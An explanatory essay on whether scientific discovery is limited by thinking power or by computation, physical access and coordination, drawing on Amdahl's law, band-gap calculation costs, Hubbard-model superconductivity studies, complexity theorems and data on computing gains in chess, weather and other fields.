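# Is scientific discovery limited by computation, energy, materials and coordination, or by thinking power?

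## What does it mean for scientific discovery to have a bottleneck?

Discovering something new about nature or mathematics takes resources. Somebody has to think of a question and a way to answer it. Often somebody also has to run a long calculation, or build an instrument and wait while it collects data, and a university, company or government has to pay for the work and decide which projects go first. Skilled thinkers have usually been scarce, so universities and laboratories were organized around their time. That has begun to change. In 2025 and 2026 AI systems took on a growing share of the reading, reasoning and programming in research, which has revived the old question of which resource limits the pace of discovery. Scientists, economists and the heads of AI companies give different answers. They disagree partly about facts, but a fair amount of the disagreement comes from using the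 word "bottleneck" loosely.

### Four inputs

DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment, at a laboratory like Los Alamos, where DeBardeleben works. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, propose 10,000 compositions. Simulations cut the list to forty. The research programme picks six to make, and only two of those fit into the instrument schedule. Then someone has to check the measurements against calibration records, and a project leader may have to choose between the sample they would learn the most from and the one an urgent mission needs.

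Thinking power generates the 10,000 proposals. It is the supply of reasoning, from people or machines, that research can use to produce ideas, proofs, designs and code and to interpret results. Cutting the proposals to forty requires simulation, which is calculating step by step how a system behaves under rules the scientist assumes govern it. Making and measuring the samples requires physical access, meaning energy, materials, instruments, specimens and elapsed time. Coordination consists of choosing, scheduling, paying and signing off.

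Coordination is the vaguest of the four, and it covers at least two problems. One is bureaucracy. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites Mike Lauer, a former official of the US National Institutes of Health, for an estimate that American scientists spend roughly 45 per cent of their time on administration. The other is the difficulty of getting many researchers to work together. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the means of dividing, coordinating and merging work as a separate input, so a project without enough of them cannot absorb more researchers, human or artificial.

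Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* divides the list differently, into five categories that separate deep insight from routine labour and treat verification on its own. But verification can also be counted under whichever input it uses. A computer can check some mathematical proofs in milliseconds, while testing a new drug requires patients and takes years.

### The marginal test

A bottleneck is the input that would speed up discovery most if it alone were increased. We can find it by imagining each input doubled in turn, with the others unchanged, and comparing how much faster discoveries would arrive.

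An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. Economists call inputs complements when a shortage of one limits the use of the other. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, brought this idea into the AI debate with his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which asks how much more intelligence helps when other inputs are limited. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence", and economists such as Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, have since built formal models of it.

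Particle physics shows how the test works. Physicists already have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose among them, so Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Theorists are indispensable to particle physics but aren't its bottleneck, because the test is how much one more unit of an input would help, regardless of the input's overall importance.

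The bottleneck can also change as soon as someone relieves it. An airline that doubles its planes may run short of pilots. The usual sign of such a change is a growing queue, and one may be forming in science now. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Respondents said that AI saved them about seven hours a week, and nearly half said that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. The survey is only suggestive, because ideas have become easy to write down, and a long list of untested ones shows a shortage of laboratory time only if many of them are worth testing.

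The bottleneck also depends on the period considered. The number of accelerators or animal laboratories is more or less fixed over a year, but over twenty years clever people or machines might design a better accelerator, or a cell-culture method that replaces the animals. Amodei therefore expects other inputs to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less so later. Two people can name different bottlenecks for the same field because they are considering different periods.

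Sometimes discovery is limited but has no bottleneck in this sense, because more of any input would barely help. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they swamp any forecast, so even a very powerful AI could predict only marginally further ahead than people and computers do today. Amodei's example is three bodies moving under one another's gravity.

### Three kinds of discovery

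*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) quotes the physicist Victor Weisskopf's distinction between "intensive" research, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" research, which explains phenomena using known laws. Weisskopf classed high-energy physics as intensive and solid-state physics, plasma physics and perhaps biology as extensive, and remarked that there is always much less intensive research going on. Anderson complained that a colleague in materials science seemed to equate extensive research with device engineering. The complaint is fair, because explaining why something happens is a different job from finding something that works. Discovery can therefore mean finding laws, explaining phenomena or finding things that work, and each tends to be limited by a shortage of something different.

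Finding a new law usually requires observations that existing laws cannot explain or that can distinguish between rival theories. If those observations can be made only at very high energies or very great distances, the bottleneck is probably physical access, as in particle physics.

Working out what known laws imply is different, because the laws already determine the answer in principle. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that physicists knew the laws behind a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble" (a University of Rochester physics page reproduces the passage). This suggests that more computing power would help, but Anderson's own example, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, called superconductivity, is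 less clear. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it for thirty years before anyone did. People who study bottlenecks disagree on questions like whether those physicists lacked calculation or an idea.

Mathematics is the purest case of discovery without measurement, because theorems follow from axioms. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate answer takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where every test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

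Finding a design or substance that works, such as a drug, an alloy or a battery electrolyte, requires identifying one success among an enormous number of candidates and running a trial to confirm it. It seldom requires a new scientific law. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that after an AI agent proposes a new medicinal molecule, clinical testing can still take a decade. For this reason, they expect AI to speed up science very unevenly, with fields that can check results by computer moving ahead of the rest.

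### Amdahl's law

If thinking became ten times faster, or instantaneous, how much faster would research go? The standard tool for answering this is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967) asked how much engineers could gain by linking many processors together. About 40 per cent of the instructions in typical production runs managed data, and this housekeeping had to happen in sequence, so extra processors could not share it. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Halving it would leave a fifth of the work sequential, so the machine could run at most five times faster, however many processors engineers added. Cutting it to a third would leave a little over an eighth, which would raise the limit to about seven times.

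The paper contains no equation, but the usual formula is short. If a fraction f of a job goes S times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / S)

If a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five years of waiting for measurements, making the thinking instantaneous would leave five years, so the project would run twice as fast. If thinking took nine of the ten years, one year would remain and the project would run ten times as fast.

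| Share of project time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

At the top of the table, where thinking takes up little of a project, making it instant saves hardly more time than making it ten times faster. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman gives the example of a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent. Duraisamy guesses that AI could address perhaps 90 per cent of what holds back pure mathematics, which would make progress ten times faster. In commercial aviation, he guesses perhaps 30 per cent, which would make progress about 1.4 times faster, because the rest depends on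 prototypes, regulators and factories.

These are guesses, and the share f is hard to estimate even for a single laboratory, because scientists think while their experiments run and the hours overlap. The slow part can also be mental. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same algebra to people who supervise AI agents, where the slow part is the share of decisions that still need human judgement. Any time spent waiting for laboratories is added to that.

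### When better thinking shrinks the rest

The formula assumes that speeding up one part of a job doesn't shorten the other parts. This is often false in research, where a better thinker can see that three of ten planned experiments would settle the question.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this effect in AI research, using eight open-ended problems such as choosing data to train a model on. The AI model being tested described an experiment, a separate AI agent ran it on a single graphics processor, and the model read the report and chose the next experiment, up to a limit of 40 hours of processor time. The agent was the same in every run, and the tested model never touched the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, used experimental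 computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37.

In the ten-year project, instant thinking alone leaves five years of experiments. If the thinker also cuts experimental time by that factor of 2.3, a little over two years remain, and the speed-up is about 4.6 instead of 2. This is only an illustration, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores, and we shouldn't assume that a geologist or a cancer researcher could cut experiments by as much.

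Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* reports on interviews that asked AI researchers to imagine 900 times as much thinking applied to their field, through thirty digital copies of each employee, each thinking thirty times faster. The main findings were that computing power for experiments would probably become the bottleneck, but that the extra thinking could still get far more out of the same computers through better designs and smaller trials.

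Amdahl's law also assumes a job of fixed size. A laboratory with faster thinkers may not finish its existing project much sooner, but it may take on more or larger projects. Liang credits this counterpoint to Gustafson, who made it in 1988 about computers. The gain is smaller when the new projects all need the same telescope.

According to DeBardeleben, thinking can shrink the rest of the process only down to what cannot be inferred. Good reasoning can show that a measurement is unnecessary, but if the measurement is necessary and nobody has made it, reasoning cannot produce the number.

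### What the arithmetic is for

A data centre can now supply both computation and thinking, so the contrast between them no longer holds as it did when computers did sums and scientists had ideas. Engineers measure both in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A weather model uses them to simulate how air moves over time, and a language model uses them to produce a proof, a program or a plan for an experiment.

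Computation for simulation works out how a modelled piece of nature behaves, while computation for reasoning adds to thinking power, as hiring another scientist would. Jaffe and Sherburn counted the two separately. Experiments counted against the 40 hours, while the model's reasoning was limited only by a total of 120 hours of elapsed time. In an ordinary laboratory the two compete for money, and DeBardeleben notes that research agents must constantly choose whether to spend more of their budget on reasoning or on another simulation. Some programs fit neither category well. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures to predict new ones, without simulating how a protein folds or reasoning about it, and it mostly substitutes for a measurement.

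Evidence that doesn't separate computing used for simulation from computing used for reasoning can't settle much about which is the bottleneck. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the joint use of AI and supercomputers and research that is both highly novel and highly influential. This correlation is consistent with either simulation or reasoning being the bottleneck. It would also appear if well-funded groups tend to have both good scientists and good machines.

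### Three positions

Each of the three positions in the debate has a weak form, that one input matters most now, and a strong form, that hardly anything else matters. The three weak forms could all be true in different fields, but at most one of the strong forms could be true.

Advocates of simulation think the most useful thing to add today is computing power for modelling nature in more detail. The strong version of this view is that scientists already have most of the rules they need, and that only enormous calculations will produce the remaining discoveries.

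Tomašev and colleagues are among those who think the current bottleneck is in physically testing ideas and in coordinating the people, money and machines that testing requires. The strong form of this view is that more ideas and more computation will add almost nothing without more energy, materials and instruments, and better organisation.

In *A golden age of science is coming*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith calls scientists the most important input into science. On this view, the best thing to add now is more reasoning, from people or machines. A stronger version of this view holds that a large enough increase in intelligence would lead to a flood of discoveries by itself, because it would also make it possible to get around every other shortage.

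## Why might the remaining discoveries need very large simulations?

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported signs of superconductivity in a copper oxide, at temperatures well above any at which physicists had seen it before. Physicists have no reason to think that electrons in these materials, called cuprates, break the known laws. They still don't agree on how the laws produce this "high-temperature superconductivity", partly because nobody can carry out the calculation that would settle it. On the simulation view, most open problems in science are like this one. The argument has four premises:

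1. Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter.
2. Most open questions about ordinary matter ask what those laws imply.
3. People can work out many of the implications only by simulation.
4. The simulations they need are far larger than today's machines can run.

No single writer makes the whole argument. The claim about known laws goes back to a 1929 remark by Dirac, and the claim about open questions to Weisskopf's remark that extensive research always far outweighs intensive research. Stephen Wolfram proposed that some answers have no shortcut. The evidence on how much computation the simulations need comes from computational physicists and a few theorems. None of these people set out to show that science is short of computers, and Wolfram concludes instead that nobody will ever finish science.

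### Known laws and open questions

The claim about known laws is the most secure of the four, as long as "ordinary matter" means atoms at everyday energies. It doesn't cover dark matter or the first moments of the universe, where we probably lack an observation. In *The Scientist and the Simulator*, Du accepts that chemistry follows from physics and biology from chemistry, so enough computation could in theory simulate everything, but adds that this helps much less in practice than it seems to.

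It is harder to test whether most open questions concern the consequences of known laws, because there is no agreed way to count questions. The claim looks right for solid-state physics and much of chemistry, but it is shakier for biology, because many biologists want to know what evolution happened to produce, and the laws of physics also allow countless organisms that never existed.

### Computational irreducibility

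A scientist can know every rule of a system and still not know what it will do. Wolfram illustrates this in *Can AI Solve Science?* with simple programs called cellular automata. Each starts with a row of coloured cells and produces the next row by a fixed rule, which sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its neighbours. In 1981 Wolfram had a computer run every rule of one very simple kind. He expected simple patterns, but one rule, known as rule 30, produced a complicated pattern he had never imagined.

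Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that every natural process is in effect a computation, and that none of these computations is more sophisticated than the rest. To learn the outcome sooner, a person or an AI would have to compute in a more powerful way than the system itself does, which is impossible under this principle. Some processes are therefore computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn the outcome is to run every step. The principle is an unproven hypothesis about nature.

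Wolfram concedes that every irreducible system also contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that people can predict with limited effort. For example, Du points out that a physicist can predict how a gas behaves from its temperature and pressure, without tracking 10²⁵ molecules. Wolfram thinks that scientists have mostly worked inside such pockets and that AI may help them find more.

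The argument for simulation therefore requires the remaining questions to lie outside the pockets of reducibility, and irreducibility alone doesn't show that they do. Wolfram replies that we often have to answer questions about nature that we would not have chosen. That is plausible for hurricanes but less clear for superconductivity. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained the older, low-temperature kind in 1957 with a theory that fits in one paper, although a piece of metal contains an enormous number of electrons. Nobody knows whether superconductivity in the cuprates has a similarly short explanation.

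Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts. He trained one with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, each 64 cells wide, and then had it continue patterns it had not seen. It predicted the simple regions correctly but the complicated ones only roughly, and once a prediction was slightly wrong, the later ones got worse. This is weak evidence about what larger systems could do, because the network was small by current standards and its training examples could cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly 18 billion billion possible starting states for a row of 64 two-colour cells.

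Irreducibility alone doesn't show that we need huge computers. First, an irreducible process may be short. A laptop can run a thousand steps of rule 30 almost instantly, even if none of them can be skipped. Second, if a computer has to take as many steps as nature does, it may be easier to run the experiment than to simulate it. *The Physical World is the Hidden Compute*, a blog post by kevinbdsouza, describes this as "implicit computation", in which a chemist runs a reaction so that the molecules compute the answer, and then measures it. So irreducibility could just as well be an argument for more experiments. The case for big machines needs separate evidence that the calculations are large, and the best evidence comes from quantum mechanics.

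### What it costs to calculate a band gap

In many solids, no electron can have an energy within a certain range, and physicists call the width of this range the band gap. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs, and transistors depend on it. In principle, a physicist could calculate the band gap of any crystal by solving the Schrödinger equation. The solution is a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons. Electrons repel one another, so the physicist can't treat them one at a time.

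In table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. If the physicist divides space coarsely, with 10 points in each of three directions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, two electrons have a million joint positions, and 28 electrons have 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴. That is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are interchangeable, so many entries in the list repeat, but even without the repeats it would have far more entries than the Earth has atoms. Besides storing the list, the physicist would have to solve the equation.

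Physicists therefore solve easier equations that give approximate answers. The most popular approach, density functional theory (DFT), replaces the full wavefunction with the electron density, which is how much electron there is at each point in space. In the salt example, this reduces 10⁸⁴ numbers to 1,000. But physicists then have to approximate how electrons affect one another. The simplest common version, the local density approximation (LDA), treats electrons as if they were in a uniform gas. A more careful method, GW, represents their interactions better.

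Computing time typically grows as N³ for LDA and N⁴ for GW, where N is the number of electrons. Suppose a 128-core machine takes one minute to run an LDA calculation on 100 electrons, roughly the number in a simple oxide with ten atoms in its repeating unit. Suppose also that each step of GW takes as long as a step of LDA. The times for larger systems then follow from the powers alone.

| Electrons | LDA (cost grows as N³) | GW (cost grows as N⁴) |
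|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Neither LDA nor GW gives the exact answer, however long it runs. LDA often puts the band gap at half its true size or less. In 2006, van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev published results from a full version of GW that were still off by about 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 11 per cent for zinc oxide and 8 per cent for diamond, which is one of the simplest crystals.

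For larger systems, physicists give up still more detail. According to Du, computers can solve the quantum equations themselves for tens of atoms and use DFT for hundreds, but they can reach millions only with force fields, which replace the electrons with simple rules for how atoms push and pull on each other. A force field can show how a protein moves, but it can't explain superconductivity, which depends on what the electrons do.

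### What a million times more computing buys

How much a bigger computer helps depends almost entirely on how fast the required computation grows with the system's size, N. If it grows as N³, a million times more computing allows a system 100 times larger, because 100³ is a million. If it grows as N⁷, as it does for a method that many chemists use as their standard of accuracy, the same increase allows a system only about seven times larger. If each added particle doubles the computation, the same increase allows only about 20 more particles, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

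| How the cost grows | What a million times more computing allows |
|---|---|
| N³ | a system 100 times larger |
| N⁴ | a system 32 times larger |
| N⁷ | a system 7 times larger |
| doubles with each particle | about 20 more particles |

A machine a million times faster would cut the GW band gap calculation for 10,000 electrons from 19,000 years to about a week. Physicists could then study defects and irregular structures that they can't study now. The calculated band gap of diamond would be no more accurate, because its error comes from the GW approximation. For the exact wavefunction, a million times more memory would make room for only two more electrons, because each electron multiplies the list of numbers to be stored by 1,000.

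The further a calculation lies beyond today's machines, the less a somewhat bigger machine helps. If a problem needs 10⁵⁰ times more computing, doubling the world's computers brings the answer no closer in practice, and only a better approximation could help. Computing can therefore be the bottleneck only for problems in a middle range, where the computing needed grows as a modest power of the problem's size and a larger or finer calculation would change the answer. The energy that larger machines use would narrow this range further.

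### Superconductivity on a grid

High-temperature superconductivity may be in this middle range. Physicists usually study it with the Hubbard model, a simplified model in which electrons occupy the sites of a square grid. An electron can hop to a neighbouring site with strength *t*, and two electrons on the same site raise the energy by *U*. Cuprates superconduct after chemists remove some of the electrons, so the most debated case has one electron missing for every eight sites and *U* about eight times *t*.

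The rules fit in a few lines, but their consequences are very hard to calculate. Each site can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold two, so it has four possible states. A grid of 32 by 32 sites therefore has 4¹⁰²⁴ arrangements, or about 10⁶¹⁶, if the number of electrons isn't fixed. The goal is to find the lowest-energy state of the whole grid. One candidate is a superconductor with the same pairing of electrons everywhere. Another is a pattern of stripes, bands in which magnetism and electron density rise and fall. A third combines stripes with superconductivity.

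Chen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme competition between stripes and superconductivity in the hole-doped Hubbard model*, studied this problem using up to 1,024 graphics processors. They started from three mathematical forms for the wavefunction, each containing a neural network, and adjusted each to lower its energy as far as they could. No trial wavefunction can have less energy than the true lowest state, so a lower energy is always closer to the true one. In the plain model, the uniform superconductor had 0.0003*t* less energy per site than the stripes on a grid of 256 sites, but the stripes had 0.0006*t* less on a grid of 1,024 sites.

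This is good evidence that size can matter, but Chen and colleagues think the main difficulty is now accuracy. They estimate that a grid of about 400 sites is large enough to show pairing of the expected strength. On the 256-site grid, where they had an independent estimate of the exact energy, their three results were within 0.002*t* per site of it. This was more accurate than any earlier study, but the error was still several times larger than the difference they were trying to measure. They also found that the choice of starting form affects the kind of state they get, and that training the network doesn't remove this bias.

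When one study added hops between diagonal neighbours, which makes the model more like a real cuprate, it found stripes with little or no superconductivity. Two earlier studies had found strong superconductivity alongside stripes, and several others had found none. *Multi-reference variational states resolve stripe selection and local d-wave pairing* (November 2026) still describes it as a central open question whether electron pairs in the model act together across the stripes or only form locally.

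Calculations on a thousand processors have come close to an answer but have not settled it. A bigger machine would probably help, as would a less biased form for the wavefunction. Even if physicists solved the model exactly, they would still have to ask whether it leaves out something that matters in the actual material.

### What theorists have proved

Three theorems are relevant to whether someone might find a clever method that makes all such calculations easy, but people often overstate what these theorems prove.

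The first theorem concerns random sampling, which avoids listing every arrangement. In a Monte Carlo calculation, the computer visits a sample of arrangements, each in proportion to its weight, and averages over them. The computing time usually grows only as a power of the number of particles, and physicists have simulated millions of particles this way. The method breaks down for electrons because exchanging two of them flips a sign in the equations. Some arrangements then get negative weights, and a computer can't visit an arrangement a negative number of times. The usual remedy is to ignore the signs while sampling and put them back when averaging, but the positive and negative terms then nearly cancel, and the random error is much larger than the remainder.

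Troyer and Wiese show in *Computational complexity and fundamental limitations to fermionic quantum Monte Carlo simulations* that this "sign problem" grows quickly because the average sign shrinks exponentially as the number of particles rises or the temperature falls. If the average sign is 0.1, the computer needs roughly 100 times as many samples as it would without the signs. Doubling the number of particles lowers the average sign to 0.01 and raises that factor to roughly 10,000.

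Troyer and Wiese then prove that a method that removed every sign problem quickly would also quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. Almost no computer scientist expects that to be possible. The proof starts from a spin glass, a grid of tiny magnets in which some neighbours prefer to point the same way and others prefer to point opposite ways. Deciding whether any arrangement has an energy below a given limit is one of the hardest problems in NP. Troyer and Wiese rewrite the spin glass as a quantum system whose difficulty lies entirely in the signs, because without them it becomes an ordinary magnet that is easy to simulate.

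The second theorem is about DFT, in which the energy of any collection of electrons depends on their density through one universal formula, the same for salt, steel and proteins. Nobody knows the exact formula, and LDA is one approximation to it. *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Schuch and Verstraete, 2007) proves that evaluating the exact formula to high accuracy is at least as hard as any problem in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. Even a quantum computer probably can't solve the hardest of these problems quickly. The proof uses the Hubbard model with a separate magnetic field at every site, and shows how to encode any QMA problem in the fields. Anyone who could compute the universal formula quickly could then use it to solve the encoded problem.

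The third theorem goes further and identifies a question that no computer can answer in general. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) studies the difference in energy between the lowest state of a quantum system and the next one up, as the system grows without limit. Whether this spectral gap closes or stays open determines much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures. The paper constructs a family of grids whose interactions encode a computer program, so that the gap stays open if the program eventually stops and closes if it runs for ever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program stops, so none can decide in every case whether there is a gap.

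This result threatens the usual simulation method, which is to calculate larger and larger samples and extrapolate. Some of the grids that Cubitt and colleagues construct look gapless at every size up to a threshold, where a large gap suddenly appears. There is no general way to calculate the threshold. In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) proved that the question stays undecidable even for one-dimensional chains with the gap defined so that it doesn't depend on the edges. They also found an algorithm that gives guaranteed upper limits on the gap, and with more computation these limits get as close to the true gap as one likes. But there is no general way to tell how close a given limit is.

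Undecidability doesn't support the case for bigger computers, because no computer of any size would help. It also applies only to infinite systems. A real sample has a finite number of atoms, so its spectral gap can be calculated in principle, however much computation that would take.

### Worst cases and real materials

All three theorems are about worst cases. They show that no method works quickly, or at all, for every system in some broad class, so the cuprates could still be among the easy ones. Troyer and Wiese say that special sign problems may have solutions, and point to some grid models whose sign problems physicists had already solved. According to *Sign Problem in Quantum Monte Carlo Simulation* (2022), many grid models have either no sign problem or one mild enough that computing time grows only as a power of the system's size. *Electronic structure quantum Monte Carlo* (2010)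 explains that the Hubbard model itself has no sign problem when there is exactly one electron per site, because a symmetry removes the signs. But cuprates superconduct only at other electron densities.

Nobody has a test that sorts the hard cases from the easy ones. *On the Fermion Sign Problem in Imaginary-Time Projection Continuum Quantum Monte Carlo* (2016) describes finding one as an open problem. Still, there are some reasons for optimism. Schuch and Verstraete could encode a hard puzzle only because they could set a different magnetic field at every site. A crystal repeats the same few numbers, which leaves much less room for a puzzle, though it does leave some. Cubitt and colleagues use grids that also repeat the same interactions everywhere, and they encode a program in the digits of the numbers. But they call these models "highly artificial", and they could not show that any famous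 open problem is undecidable.

A cuprate becomes superconducting soon after it is cooled, so some physical process reaches that state quickly, and a quantum computer that simulated the process might reach it too. This reasoning doesn't apply to glasses and similar materials, which can go for a very long time without reaching their lowest-energy state. In such cases that state may not matter, because the real material doesn't reach it either.

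Approximate answers are often enough, too. Schuch and Verstraete note that DFT is highly successful at the lower accuracy most users need. The 2010 review proposes asking how the required computation grows for a stated error, such as a tenth of an electronvolt, instead of looking for an exact method. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) adds that worst-case results show that a wall exists but not "the distance from the wall". But approximate answers may not be enough for the Hubbard model, because the energies of its competing states differ by less than a thousandth of *t* per site.

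Real problems can still mislead in the way that the undecidable ones do. One example is a magnet whose lattice is made of linked triangles, called the kagome lattice. Xu and colleagues recount that large simulations in 2011 gave strong evidence that the simplest model of this magnet has a spectral gap. Later simulations, on infinitely long cylinders, found signs that it has none, and the question is still open. Their own method guarantees that any gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours, which doesn't settle the question.

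### What quantum computers have done

Quantum computers could help with some of these simulations, but perhaps not all. Their basic units, qubits, obey quantum mechanics themselves, so a machine with 72 of them can hold a state that an ordinary computer would need 2⁷², or nearly five thousand billion billion, numbers to write down. Theorists have proved that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate how a quantum system changes over time. But the result of Schuch and Verstraete suggests that finding the lowest-energy state is sometimes too hard even for a quantum computer. Troyer and Wiese had similar doubts about quantum simulators, in which physicists trap very cold atoms with laser light so that they behave like electrons in a Hubbard model. Some quantum systems take exponentially long to settle, and a copy would be just as slow.

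By late 2026 quantum computers could run versions of the running example but had not solved it. In *Superconducting pairing correlations on a trapped-ion quantum computer* (2025), Granet, Lin and colleagues used Quantinuum's Helios computer to measure the correlations between electron pairs that mark a superconductor. They found them in three variants of the Hubbard model, including a checkerboard version with one electron missing for every six sites. None of these was the disputed case, and in the checkerboard version they prepared only an approximation to the lowest-energy state. The company Phasecraft, working with Google, used 72 qubits to follow the motion of electrons in a two-dimensional Hubbard model, a motion no ordinary computer could track exactly. *Programmable digital quantum simulation of 2D Fermi-Hubbard dynamics using 72 superconducting qubits* (2025), which describes that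 work, says that real crystals are still beyond such machines. Meanwhile Chen and colleagues were calculating approximate states of 1,024 sites on ordinary processors.

Other results are closer to real materials, but they haven't yet answered an open question. In March IBM (2026) announced that a quantum computer, working with conventional ones, had reproduced a national laboratory's measurements of real magnetic materials. This is a useful check on the machine, but the measurements already existed. In July IBM (2026) and the software company Algorithmiq announced a simulation of an irregular quantum material. They said that eight months after they first posted the problem, no conventional method could reproduce the results reliably across the whole range. Because conventional methods disagreed with one another, the team tested the machine by deliberately changing its noise, running the problem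 on several processors and checking that the answer stayed the same. They had also chosen a model that would be hard for conventional computers, so the result is more a demonstration of the hardware than a finding about a particular material.

Claims that a problem is out of reach for conventional computers deserve caution. In October 2025 the company BlueQubit ran a test problem on Quantinuum's hardware in about two hours, and estimated that its best conventional method would need 3.2 million years. According to IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker*, a public record of such contests, a new conventional method solved the problem in February 2026 in between a few seconds and an hour. Exame's *Como a IBM checou o resultado de um cálculo quântico* (2026) reports that later studies also let conventional computers simulate more of a sampling test that IBM ran with the University of Chicago. Neither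 test was a materials problem, but the 3.2-million-year estimate depended on the methods known in 2025, and so does the 19,000-year figure in the band-gap table.

### What a calculation leaves out

Suppose that computing were free and every approximation exact. Simulation would still have two limits.

A simulation contains only the rules its programmers gave it. As kevinbdsouza puts it, the assumptions of the simulator "can become the boundary of the discovery process". No simulation built on the known laws will produce a new particle that those laws leave out. A simulation can still produce patterns that nobody expected, as Wolfram's did with rule 30, and such a pattern may deserve to be called a law at its own level. It can also help to expose a missing rule. If someone solved the Hubbard model exactly and found no superconductivity where the cuprates have it, physicists would know that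 the model lacks something. That discovery would require both the calculation and a measurement to compare it with.

The other limit is ignorance of the system itself. A physicist can't calculate the band gap of a lump of silicon without knowing whether it is crystalline, which impurities it contains and how much of each, and its temperature and pressure. That list of facts is short for a pure crystal but enormous for a living cell. Du estimates that a typical human cell contains about 10 billion protein molecules, with between 130,000 and 650,000 kinds of interaction between them. The identities of these molecules matter, unlike those of molecules in a gas. Whether a cell turns cancerous can depend on particular molecules and particular stretches of DNA.

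Programs that learn from data, such as AlphaFold, avoid part of this problem, but they need measurements to learn from. Nobody has made those measurements for most cells in most patients, and even a perfect simulation would give the wrong answer if it modelled the wrong cell.

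## What have large computations found in the last few decades?

Scientists have run simulations on the fastest available computers since the 1950s, so there is a long record for testing whether bigger calculations bring discoveries. The record needs careful judging because "a computer discovered it" can mean several things. A calculation can reveal something nobody suspected, make a discovery possible by showing scientists what to look for or what a signal means, or confirm something they already believed. Perhaps most often, it only sharpens a prediction they could already make roughly.

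Most of the record consists of separate cases, but one study has tried to measure what computing contributes across several fields at once.

### Ten times more computing in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered decades of records on computer chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. They measured computing power rather than spending, the usual measure in economics, because a dollar buys far more computation now than in 1990. For chess they used the number of positions a program examined per second, and for Go the program's floating-point operations per second. For weather they used the total capacity of the computers at NOAA, the American weather agency, and for oil the capacity of BP's supercomputers. For proteins they multiplied the number of processors by their speed and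 running time.

They plotted performance in each field against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the gain from each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times more computing | Variation explained by computing | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
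| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecast | 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 22 |
| Proteins | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Elo is the chess rating system, and 242 points is half the gap between a master and a grandmaster, according to the study. For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, computing explained between 73 and 92 per cent of the variation.

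The main finding is that performance improves by the same amount each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor, so steady progress needs exponentially growing computers. NOAA's average error on three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. If the fitted trend continued, cutting the error by one more degree would take about a thousand times more computing. In chess, one reason is that the number of positions to consider grows exponentially with the number of moves a program looks ahead. If each player always had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean considering 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean considering a million.

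These fields were able to keep improving for decades because the price of computing was also falling exponentially. Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow or become very expensive as chips improve less quickly.

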